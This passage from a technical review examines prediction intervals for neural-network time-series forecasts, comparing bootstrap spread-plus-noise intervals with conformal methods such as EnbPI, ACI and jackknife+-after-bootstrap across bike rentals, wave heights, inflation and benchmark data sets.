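The low figure for the spread alone matters because some researchers omit the noise. In their review of hydrological forecasting, Nourani and colleagues give a bootstrap formula that uses only the variance between networks. By contrast, *Forecasting crude oil futures price with energy uncertainty* uses one fitted network and adds randomly drawn training errors to its forecasts. Its 95% intervals for three months ahead contained 92% to 93% of outcomes, which is much closer to the target than Petneházi's intervals would probably have been without their noise term.

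### Why coverage exceeded the target

Petneházi noted that all his intervals had more than 90% coverage, as in the earlier experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, and suggested that more work on the noise network might bring coverage closer to the target. Chance is unlikely to explain the excess, which was six percentage points for the GRU. If the 5,200 test hours were independent, coverage would have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. Even if each day's intervals either all contained the observed values or all missed them, the standard deviation over the 217 test days would be about two points.

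The mean absolute errors suggest that the intervals were too wide. With an average standard deviation of 37.9, a 90% interval should have a mean width of about 125. The LSTM's intervals were 15% wider, which would give 94% coverage, and the GRU's were 25% wider, which would give 96%. Both figures match the reported coverage.

Two features of the method described earlier probably contributed. The interval uses the spread of individual ensemble members around a forecast that averages 50 of them, and the floor at zero raises the noise estimate. With these variances, the floor would raise the noise estimate by only 6% to 9%, which explains at most a quarter of the LSTM's excess variance. The spread could explain the rest only if most of the spread came from training randomness that averaging removes. An imperfect noise network may therefore also have contributed, as Petneházi suspected.

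Unusually peaked errors could also raise coverage. Half of the bagged LSTM's one-step errors were smaller than 19.3 rentals, whereas the median for a normal distribution with the same RMSE would be 30.8. Pooling quiet nights with busy afternoons produces this peak even if each hour's errors are normally distributed. But if errors within the same hour are also mostly small with a few very large ones, coverage can be too high even when their variance is estimated correctly. For example, 93.5% of a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. Coverage by hour of the day would help to distinguish these explanations.

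The multi-step intervals are harder to interpret. They were 2.6 times as wide as the one-step intervals and the RMSE only doubled, yet the LSTM's coverage stayed at 94%, so the extra width must often have been in the wrong places. Combining the one-step noise variance with the multi-step spread would give a mean width of only about 210, but the reported mean is 372. Petneházi may have trained another noise network on multi-step errors, but he doesn't describe one. He also writes that he made multi-step forecasts only for the test set, but his results include multi-step intervals for left-out sequences.

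### The limits of a single test period

Petneházi's intervals didn't become too narrow when rentals grew over seven months of later data. But this kind of change favoured the method, because errors grew with rentals and the increase in rentals showed up in the noise network's inputs. A strike or a new competitor might make errors larger while rentals fell, and the noise network might then narrow the intervals when they should widen. The seven-month test was also too short to cover every season.

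An average over the whole period can hide long stretches of poor coverage. In *conformalForecast* (2026), 90% intervals for a series from New South Wales had close to 90% coverage overall, but coverage over rolling windows of 100 intervals fluctuated appreciably. Chance alone causes some fluctuation with only 100 outcomes, but a change in the series can cause a larger drop. In simulations in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026), a sudden rise in the level temporarily reduced coverage for all six methods tested, even though they continually adjust interval widths to recent errors.

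Rare conditions cause a similar problem. Nourani and colleagues describe a study in which bootstrapped networks were suitable for forecasting river flow but had limitations at high flows, because the training data contained few examples of them. Since floods make up a very small share of the record, overall coverage can look right even if the intervals miss most of them.

### Wave heights at three buoys

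In *A Novel Framework for Significant Wave Height Prediction*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built bootstrap intervals for hourly wave heights at three US buoys. They compared their recurrent network, which first extracts wave frequencies from the data, with a plain LSTM and several other models. The LSTM's coverage was close to each of the three nominal levels at all three buoys.

| Buoy | Coverage, 85% level | Coverage, 90% level | Coverage, 95% level | Reported width, 90% level |
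|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Florida | 84.0 | 89.6 | 93.9 | 3.62 |
| Southern California | 84.5 | 89.4 | 94.3 | 1.40 |
| Off the Columbia River | 84.7 | 89.3 | 94.8 | 3.79 |

Their own network did about as well, with 90% intervals that contained 89.5% to 90.2% of outcomes and were slightly narrower. At the California and Columbia River buoys, bootstrapped intervals from decision-tree models and a naive forecast contained only 69% to 80% of outcomes, even though they were wider than the LSTM's.

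The reported widths are hard to believe. Zhang and colleagues define width as a share of the range of the outcomes, so a value of 3.62 would mean that the average interval was more than three times as wide as that range. Intervals that wide should contain nearly every outcome, not 90%. The widths might instead be in metres, but that fits only the California buoy. Based on their network's errors 12 hours ahead, 90% intervals there should be about 1.3 metres wide, which is close to the reported 1.33. At the other two buoys, the reported widths are more than twice the width estimated this way.

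The paper also doesn't state the forecast horizon for these intervals or what was resampled. It describes the method as generating many simulated forecast paths, which could mean training networks on resampled data or adding resampled errors to one network's forecasts. The results show that some form of bootstrap can give good coverage with an LSTM, but they don't show that the coverage came from disagreement between retrained networks.

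### Slopes beside a high-speed railway

The Chinese-language paper *基于机器学习的高铁边坡位移预测不确定性度量与应用* follows Petneházi's method more closely. It forecasts the movement of slopes beside the Hangzhou–Shaoxing–Taizhou high-speed railway. GRUs trained on resamples provide the forecast and the spread, and a separate network estimates the noise. Changing the inputs or the forecasting algorithm changed the spread, and the intervals changed with it. This is useful, but an interval that widens when the inputs get worse can still be too narrow.

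### US inflation before and after 2020

Goulet Coulombe, Frenette and Klieber (2023), in *From Reactive to Proactive Volatility Modeling with Hemisphere Neural Networks*, tested resampled networks over a much longer period, from 2007 to 2022. Their network has shared early layers and splits into one part for the mean and another for the variance. They trained 1,000 such networks on quarterly US economic data, each on 80% of the data, drawn in blocks of eight quarters. They retrained the networks every two years as new data arrived.

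Each quarter is missing from the training data of about 200 networks, so their average error on that quarter measures how well they predict data they weren't trained on. The researchers use these left-out errors to correct the predicted variance. They fit a line relating the logarithm of the squared error to the logarithm of the predicted variance, then rescale the result. They don't add the disagreement between networks as a separate term, so their intervals depend more on the left-out errors than on that disagreement.

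The 68% intervals for inflation one quarter ahead contained the actual value in 35 of 52 quarters (67.3%) between 2007 and 2019. Extending the test to the end of 2022 reduced coverage to 40 of 64 quarters (62.5%). Only five of the 12 added quarters were inside their intervals, when about eight should have been. If the quarters were independent, a result this low would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so the evidence of a breakdown is suggestive but not conclusive.

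The forecasts also got worse. Before 2020, their RMSE was 7% lower than a benchmark model's, but over the full period it was 12% higher. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report a score for the whole forecast distribution instead of mean interval widths, and this score went from 4% better than the benchmark to 5% worse. A test that ended in 2019 would have shown almost perfect coverage and no sign of the problem.

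For economic growth, the same researchers leave 2020 out of the results that extend to 2022. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026), which still uses this network as a benchmark, also excludes that year for growth and unemployment. This is reasonable because a few enormous errors would otherwise dominate the comparison between models, but it removes the quarters in which a forecaster would have most needed a reliable interval.

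## Setting the width from errors on left-out data

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used left-out errors to correct a predicted variance. A forecaster can also drop the variances, the noise network and the bell curve, and keep only the bagged forecast. The interval then extends on either side of the forecast by a distance that 90% of the left-out errors do not exceed. Methods that set the width from ranked errors on data the model didn't train on are called conformal.

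### Ten errors and the rank of the eleventh

Suppose a network forecasts ten hours that it didn't train on, and its errors, sorted by size, are 2, 5, 7, 8, 11, 14, 18, 21, 30 and 46 rentals. It then forecasts an eleventh hour. If the eleven errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the eleven ranks. It has a 1/11 probability of being the largest, so a range of 46 rentals either side of the forecast contains the outcome with a probability of 10/11, or 90.9%. For a forecast of 100 rentals, the interval runs from 54 to 146.

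Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, give the general rule. With $n$ errors and a nominal level of $1-\alpha$, the half-width is the error with rank

$$\big\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\big\rceil$$

For ten errors and a 90% level, the interval uses the tenth-smallest error. Using the ninth, 30, would give a coverage of only 9/11, or 81.8%. A 95% level would require an eleventh error, which doesn't exist, so the interval is infinite. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 errors. With thousands of errors, the correction is negligible.

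This argument doesn't require a bell curve, an unbiased network or a correct estimate of the noise. A poor network makes larger errors, so its intervals are wider, but their coverage stays the same. Contarino and colleagues tested 54 network designs on each of ten data sets and found that the number of layers, number of units and type of unit had no significant effect on the coverage of conformal intervals. Most of these choices did affect the coverage of intervals built from the spread plus the noise.

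However, exchangeability is a strong condition for a time series. If rain makes the forecast far too high at 3 p.m., a large error at 4 p.m. is more likely. If rentals grow, the next error would probably rank among last year's largest.

### Jackknife+-after-bootstrap

The simplest conformal method, split conformal, sets part of the data aside for computing errors, which leaves less for training. A bagged ensemble doesn't need to set data aside, because every sequence is absent from about 37% of the resamples. But the ranking argument no longer applies exactly, because in an ensemble of 50 members, each left-out error comes from an average of about 18 members' forecasts, while the new forecast averages all 50.

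Kim and colleagues dealt with this mismatch in 2020 with a method called jackknife+-after-bootstrap. Xu and Xie (2020), in *Conformal prediction for time series*, describe how it works. For each training sequence $i$, let $\bar y_{-i}$ be the average of the members that didn't train on it, and let $e_i=|y_i-\bar y_{-i}(x_i)|$ be its left-out error. The forecaster applies the same average to the new input $x$, then subtracts and adds that error:

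$$\Big[\ \alpha\text{ quantile of }\big\{\bar y_{-i}(x)-e_i\big\},\quad (1-\alpha)\text{ quantile of }\big\{\bar y_{-i}(x)+e_i\big\}\ \Big]$$

If the data are exchangeable and the forecaster draws the number of ensemble members at random, this interval provably has a coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$, so a nominal 90% interval contains at least 80% of outcomes. Computing the interval requires no further training. In a large ensemble, all the averages $\bar y_{-i}(x)$ are close to the bagged forecast, so the interval is nearly the bagged forecast plus or minus the 90th percentile of the left-out errors.

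### EnbPI

Xu and Xie adapted this idea to time series and called the result EnbPI, short for ensemble batch prediction intervals. In the version that Stocker and colleagues describe, the forecaster

1. trains $M$ members on resamples of the $T$ training sequences;
2. averages, for each training sequence, only the members that did not train on it, as Heskes does when estimating the noise;
3. records the absolute errors $e_i$ of these averages;
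4. forecasts the next hour with the bagged average, and adds and subtracts the 90th percentile of the recorded errors; and
5. adds the new error to the list once the outcome is known, deletes the oldest error, and returns to step 4.

The members never need retraining. Xu and Xie find 20 to 50 of them sufficient, the same range Heskes recommends. Xu and Xie's own version keeps the sign of each error and searches for the narrowest range that contains 90% of the errors, so the interval can be asymmetric, like that of the percentile bootstrap.

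The first errors on the list may be too small, because the left-out sequences they come from overlap with neighbours in the training set. Xu and Xie mention a block bootstrap, but with as many blocks as observations, each block holds only one observation. Step 5 gradually replaces the first errors with errors from real forecasts of unseen hours. For Petneházi's 12,000 training sequences, though, replacing the whole list would take 500 days, more than twice the length of his test period. A shorter list adapts faster but gives a less reliable percentile. With 100 independent errors, the true coverage of a nominal 90% interval typically varies by three percentage points from one list to another.

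### Assumptions in place of exchangeability

Xu and Xie replace exchangeability with two assumptions. The noise in the most recent $T+1$ outcomes must be independent and have the same distribution throughout, although the series itself may be dependent and may change over time. The network's error about the true mean must also be small. If $\delta_T$ bounds that error and $L$ bounds the density of the noise, the coverage of a nominal $1-\alpha$ interval differs from $1-\alpha$ by at most

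$$12\sqrt{\frac{\ln(16T)}{T}}+4(L+1)\big(\delta_T^{2/3}+\delta_T\big)$$

Both terms vanish if the data grow and the network approaches the true mean, so coverage converges to the target. For any realistic amount of data, the bound is nearly useless. With $T=12{,}000$, the first term alone is 0.38, so the guaranteed coverage of a nominal 90% interval is at most 52%. Reducing that term to one percentage point would take about 29 million sequences. Xu and Xie call the bound a worst case, and coverage in their experiments is much closer to the target. Those experiments are therefore stronger evidence for EnbPI than the theorem is.

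The noise may also be correlated if the correlation fades quickly enough, but the bound then shrinks more slowly. Stocker and colleagues similarly show that the coverage of split conformal intervals falls only slightly below the nominal level in a stationary series with weak dependence. They consider changes in the distribution the more serious threat.

The theorem applies to coverage at a given input, which is a stronger property than average coverage, but only when the noise has the same distribution at every input. Hourly rentals don't meet this condition because they are harder to predict in the afternoon than at night.

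### One width for every input

At any given moment, the basic EnbPI interval has the same width for every input. Suppose forecast errors are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 10 rentals at night and 50 during the day, and night and day hours are equally common. The 90th percentile of all the absolute errors is about 64. An interval extending 64 rentals either side of the forecast contains practically every night-time outcome but only 80% of the daytime ones. To contain 90% of each, the interval would have to extend about 16 rentals either side at night and 82 during the day.

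One remedy is to use a separate ensemble for each kind of hour. Xu and Xie did this for solar radiation in Atlanta, with one ensemble for the middle of the day and another for the earlier and later hours. The intervals were about 388 units wide around midday and 254 at other times. Coverage was between 85% and 90% at each of eight hours, against a target of 90%, even though they removed a quarter of the data at random to make the test harder.

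Another remedy brings back the spread. The forecaster divides each left-out error by the members' standard deviation for that input, takes the 90th percentile $q$ of these ratios, and multiplies it by the standard deviation for the new input:

$$r_i=\frac{|y_i-\bar y_{-i}(x_i)|}{S(x_i)},\qquad \text{interval: }\ \bar y(x)\pm q\,S(x)$$

The standard deviation $S(x_i)$ should also come from the members that missed sequence $i$, because members that trained on it probably agree more closely.

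The overall size of the spread no longer matters. If every $S(x)$ were half as large, $q$ would double and the intervals would stay the same. The spread only has to be larger where the errors are larger. If $S$ is 2 at night and 4 during the day, the half-widths in the example become 32 and 64, so the night-time intervals are half as wide as they were without scaling. If $S$ were instead 4 at night and 2 during the day, the night-time half-width would be 128, twice what it was without scaling.

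However, coverage is 90% in both groups only if the spread is proportional to the errors, which a correct ranking does not guarantee. In the example, the errors are five times as large during the day but the spread is only twice as large, so daytime coverage is still about 80%. Proportionality is hard to achieve when noise dominates, as it seems to in Petneházi's test, where the spread made up only about a fifth of the interval's variance. Members may agree closely about the mean for a busy hour even when the outcome is very uncertain.

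It therefore makes sense to divide by an estimate that includes the noise. Heskes's data-based factor already does almost this with the combined standard deviation $s(x)$. Xu and Xie divide by an estimated noise scale instead. In a simulation where the noise varied strongly with the input, their 90% intervals had 88% coverage when they trained on 10% of the data and 90% coverage when they trained on 40% or more. Neither kind of scaling accounts for skewed errors. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* makes this point about a similar method for dropout networks, and tests scores that use the full distribution of the members' outputs.

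Xu and Xie also propose sequential predictive conformal inference, or SPCI, which predicts the percentiles of the next error from recent errors. In a simulated series with a repeating pattern, SPCI reduced the mean width from 25.1 to 11.4 and kept coverage at about 90%. An interval only about 4 units wide would have been enough for the noise alone, so most of the original width came from the forecasting network's own errors. SPCI could predict part of those errors, but a better network might have avoided them.

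### When the series changes

Suppose a city doubles its rental stations and every new error is larger than any error on the list. The 90th percentile reaches the new errors only once they make up more than a tenth of the list. With 12,000 errors, this takes 1,200 hours, or 50 days, and the intervals may miss nearly every outcome until then. With 100 errors, it takes about ten hours. Xu and Xie cut the list to 100 in their simulations of sudden changes. They also retrained the ensemble, assuming that the forecaster knows when the change happened. Without retraining, the interval widens but remains centred on forecasts that are too low.

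Adaptive conformal inference, or ACI, reacts to misses directly. Gibbs and Candès proposed it in 2021, and Stocker and colleagues compare it to a feedback controller. It keeps a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, which starts at the target $\alpha$ and changes after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\big(\alpha-\mathbf 1[\text{miss at time }t]\big)$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and a step size of $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits offset one miss. After twelve misses in a row, the working rate falls below zero and the interval becomes infinite, or as wide as the largest recorded error allows. A larger step size makes the width adjust faster but also makes it less stable.

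The long-run share of misses approaches the target for any series, as long as each outcome becomes known before the next forecast. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the network or the noise, but it is easy to satisfy with uninformative intervals. For example, reporting an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would also give 90% coverage.

The table compares the methods' coverage guarantees at a nominal level of 90%. The first row is for the interval built from the spread and a noise network. Xu and Xie point out that no method can guarantee coverage at every input without further assumptions, even if the data are exchangeable.

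| Method | Average coverage | Coverage for a given input | Coverage after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread plus noise | 90% if both variances are right and errors are bell-shaped | 90% under the same conditions at that input | No guarantee |
| Split conformal | At least 90% if the data are exchangeable | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Jackknife+-after-bootstrap | At least 80% if the data are exchangeable | No guarantee | No guarantee |
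| EnbPI | Approaches 90% if the network approaches the true mean | Approaches 90% if the noise is also alike at every input | No guarantee until new errors fill the list and the network is accurate again |
| ACI | 90% in the long run | No guarantee | 90% in the long run, but possibly far less soon after the change |

### Bootstrap and conformal intervals on 11 data sets

Contarino and colleagues compared 20 versions of bootstrap and conformal methods on 11 data sets, none of them time series. One data set consisted of images of rotated digits, and the others were standard regression problems such as predicting house prices or concrete strength. For each data set, they held out 100 random cases, built 95% intervals for them, and repeated this ten times.

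In cross-conformal prediction, the forecaster splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains 20 networks, each on all the parts but one, and records each network's errors on the part it was not trained on. For any possible outcome of a new case, the forecaster calculates the error each network would have made and the share of that network's recorded errors that are larger. The interval contains all the outcomes for which the average share is at least 5%. Bootstrap conformal prediction works the same way, except that each network is trained on a resample and its errors are recorded on the cases left out of that resample.

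The table shows the published results averaged over the 11 data sets. A relative width of 1 means that a version had the narrowest intervals of the 20 on a given data set.

| Method | Networks trained | Mean coverage (%) | Mean relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, spread plus constant noise | 100 | 98.1 | 1.34 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 1,000 | 97.8 | 1.27 |
| Bootstrap conformal, 20 resamples | 20 | 97.0 | 1.22 |
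| Cross-conformal, 20 parts | 20 | 96.6 | 1.13 |
| Cross-conformal, 5 parts | 5 | 96.5 | 1.15 |
| Split conformal | 1 | 94.5 | 1.39 |
| Full conformal | 10,001 | 94.9 | 1.16 |

Full conformal prediction needs so many networks because it trains a new one for each of 100 possible outcomes of each of the 100 test cases. Split conformal trains only one network, but on half the data, so its intervals were wide and varied greatly between repetitions. Cross-conformal with five parts did almost as well as with 20, and took a twentieth of the computation of the least demanding bootstrap. Cross-conformal also did better than bootstrap conformal, probably because a network that leaves out one part in 20 is trained on 95% of the cases, while a resample contains about 63%.

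The comparison is less fair to the spread-plus-noise interval because the version that Contarino and colleagues tested has the double-counting problem described earlier. In the running example, its noise estimate is 17 instead of 9, so adding the spread of 4 gives a total variance of 21 instead of 13. The double counting alone makes the interval 27% too wide and raises the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to 98.7%. In the table, the bootstrap intervals are about 19% wider than the cross-conformal ones and have a coverage of 98.1%. Removing the double counting might eliminate most of the difference in width, but not the difference in the computation needed for training.

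The extra width helped in difficult subgroups. Of 81 test cases from Boston neighbourhoods beside the Charles River, where houses cost more, the spread-plus-noise intervals covered 95%. The two conformal methods, split and cross-conformal, covered 79% and 86%, but the paper's text and table differ on which figure belongs to which method. For buildings with a predicted heating load between 20 and 30 units, the bootstrap intervals covered 99% of cases, cross-conformal 94% and split conformal 81%. These conformal methods had good average coverage, but they don't scale the width of their intervals to the difficulty of each case.

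Contarino and colleagues also tried replacing the absolute error with a smoothed estimate of how common each error is. This narrowed conformal intervals by 5.8% on average but sometimes reduced coverage too much. On the concrete data, the coverage of cross-conformal with 20 parts fell from 96% to 89%.

Cross-conformal prediction on a time series should use consecutive stretches as the parts, with a gap between each part and the training data. Randomly chosen parts would have the same overlap problem as left-out sequences.

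### Tests on time series

Xu and Xie tested EnbPI on hourly solar radiation in Atlanta during 2018, with 25 members and a nominal level of 90%. In the results below, the only inputs are past radiation values.

| Share of the year used for training | EnbPI: coverage (%), width | Jackknife+-after-bootstrap: coverage (%), width | ACI: coverage (%), width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.3, 205 | 74.7, 116 | 82.8, 179 |
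| 19% | 89.7, 215 | 77.7, 148 | 89.1, 222 |
| 28% | 90.5, 227 | 81.9, 180 | 90.9, 212 |

The coverage of jackknife+-after-bootstrap fell below its guaranteed minimum of 80% in two of the three cases, so the data were not exchangeable. It computes left-out errors in much the same way as EnbPI, so most of the difference in coverage probably comes from EnbPI updating its errors. The training data came from the start of the year, when the sun is weak, and errors from those weeks don't predict summer errors well. With 10% of the year for training, EnbPI replaces its whole list of errors about every five weeks.

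Even with updating, EnbPI's coverage dropped to between 87% and 88% when Xu and Xie added weather inputs, and in the separate test by hour of the day, coverage over 30-day windows was much lower around the summer. In a test with 2,000 observations, half of them for training, adding the hour of the day as an input reduced EnbPI's mean interval width from 110 to 73, while coverage rose from 88% to 89%.

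Stocker and colleagues compared the methods on simulated series, with 50 repetitions of 300 test values each. They used a simple linear forecaster, so their results don't reflect the randomness in training neural networks. On stationary series, EnbPI, ACI and split conformal all had close to 90% coverage, but EnbPI's intervals were the widest. When the level of the series jumped by one standard deviation of the noise at the start of the test period, split conformal's coverage fell to about 84%, while EnbPI's and ACI's stayed near 90%.

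EnbPI did worse in a benchmark of more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and industries. In *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, Sabashvili (2026) forecast 12 months ahead with a standard statistical model instead of a network. Five of the eight methods reached the 90% target, including ACI and the statistical model's own bell-curve intervals. EnbPI, SPCI and a conformal method from a software library missed it, SPCI by the most. A version of split conformal that keeps a separate list of errors for each of the 12 months ahead had the best combined score for width and misses.

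Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, obtained better results for EnbPI when forecasting one step ahead. They compared six methods on electricity prices, electricity demand, temperature and wind power, with between 13,871 and 52,704 observations per series and a coverage target of 95%. They tested each method with three forecasting models: a linear model, a transformer and a convolutional network. As outcomes arrived, they computed a range for each method's average miss rate and certified the method once the whole range was at or below 5%.

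When the transformer forecast French electricity prices, EnbPI and split conformal were the first methods certified, and EnbPI had the narrower intervals. For wind power, with both the linear model and the transformer, no method was certified until near the end of the roughly 1,400-hour test period. Split conformal was certified first, followed by EnbPI, which had narrower intervals. A lack of certification is not evidence of poor coverage, because Li and Zhu prove that a procedure that rarely certifies bad methods will also rarely certify one whose coverage is exactly on target.

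Their version of EnbPI oddly centres the interval on the 95th percentile of the left-out averages $\bar y_{-i}(x)$ instead of their mean, which may have affected coverage. With 30 members, this moves the centre upward by about 0.4 times the members' standard deviation. The shift is small when noise dominates, but it makes misses below the interval more likely than misses above it.

The forecast horizon is a likely reason for the difference between the two 2026 benchmarks. The outcome of a one-step forecast arrives in time to update the list of errors before the next forecast, but the outcome of a 12-month forecast takes a year to arrive. Errors also usually grow with the horizon. If a series has independent monthly changes, the standard deviation of the error is 3.5 times as large after 12 months as after one. An interval built from one-month errors that contains 90% of outcomes one month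 ahead would then contain only about 36% a year ahead. EnbPI therefore needs a separate list of errors for each horizon.
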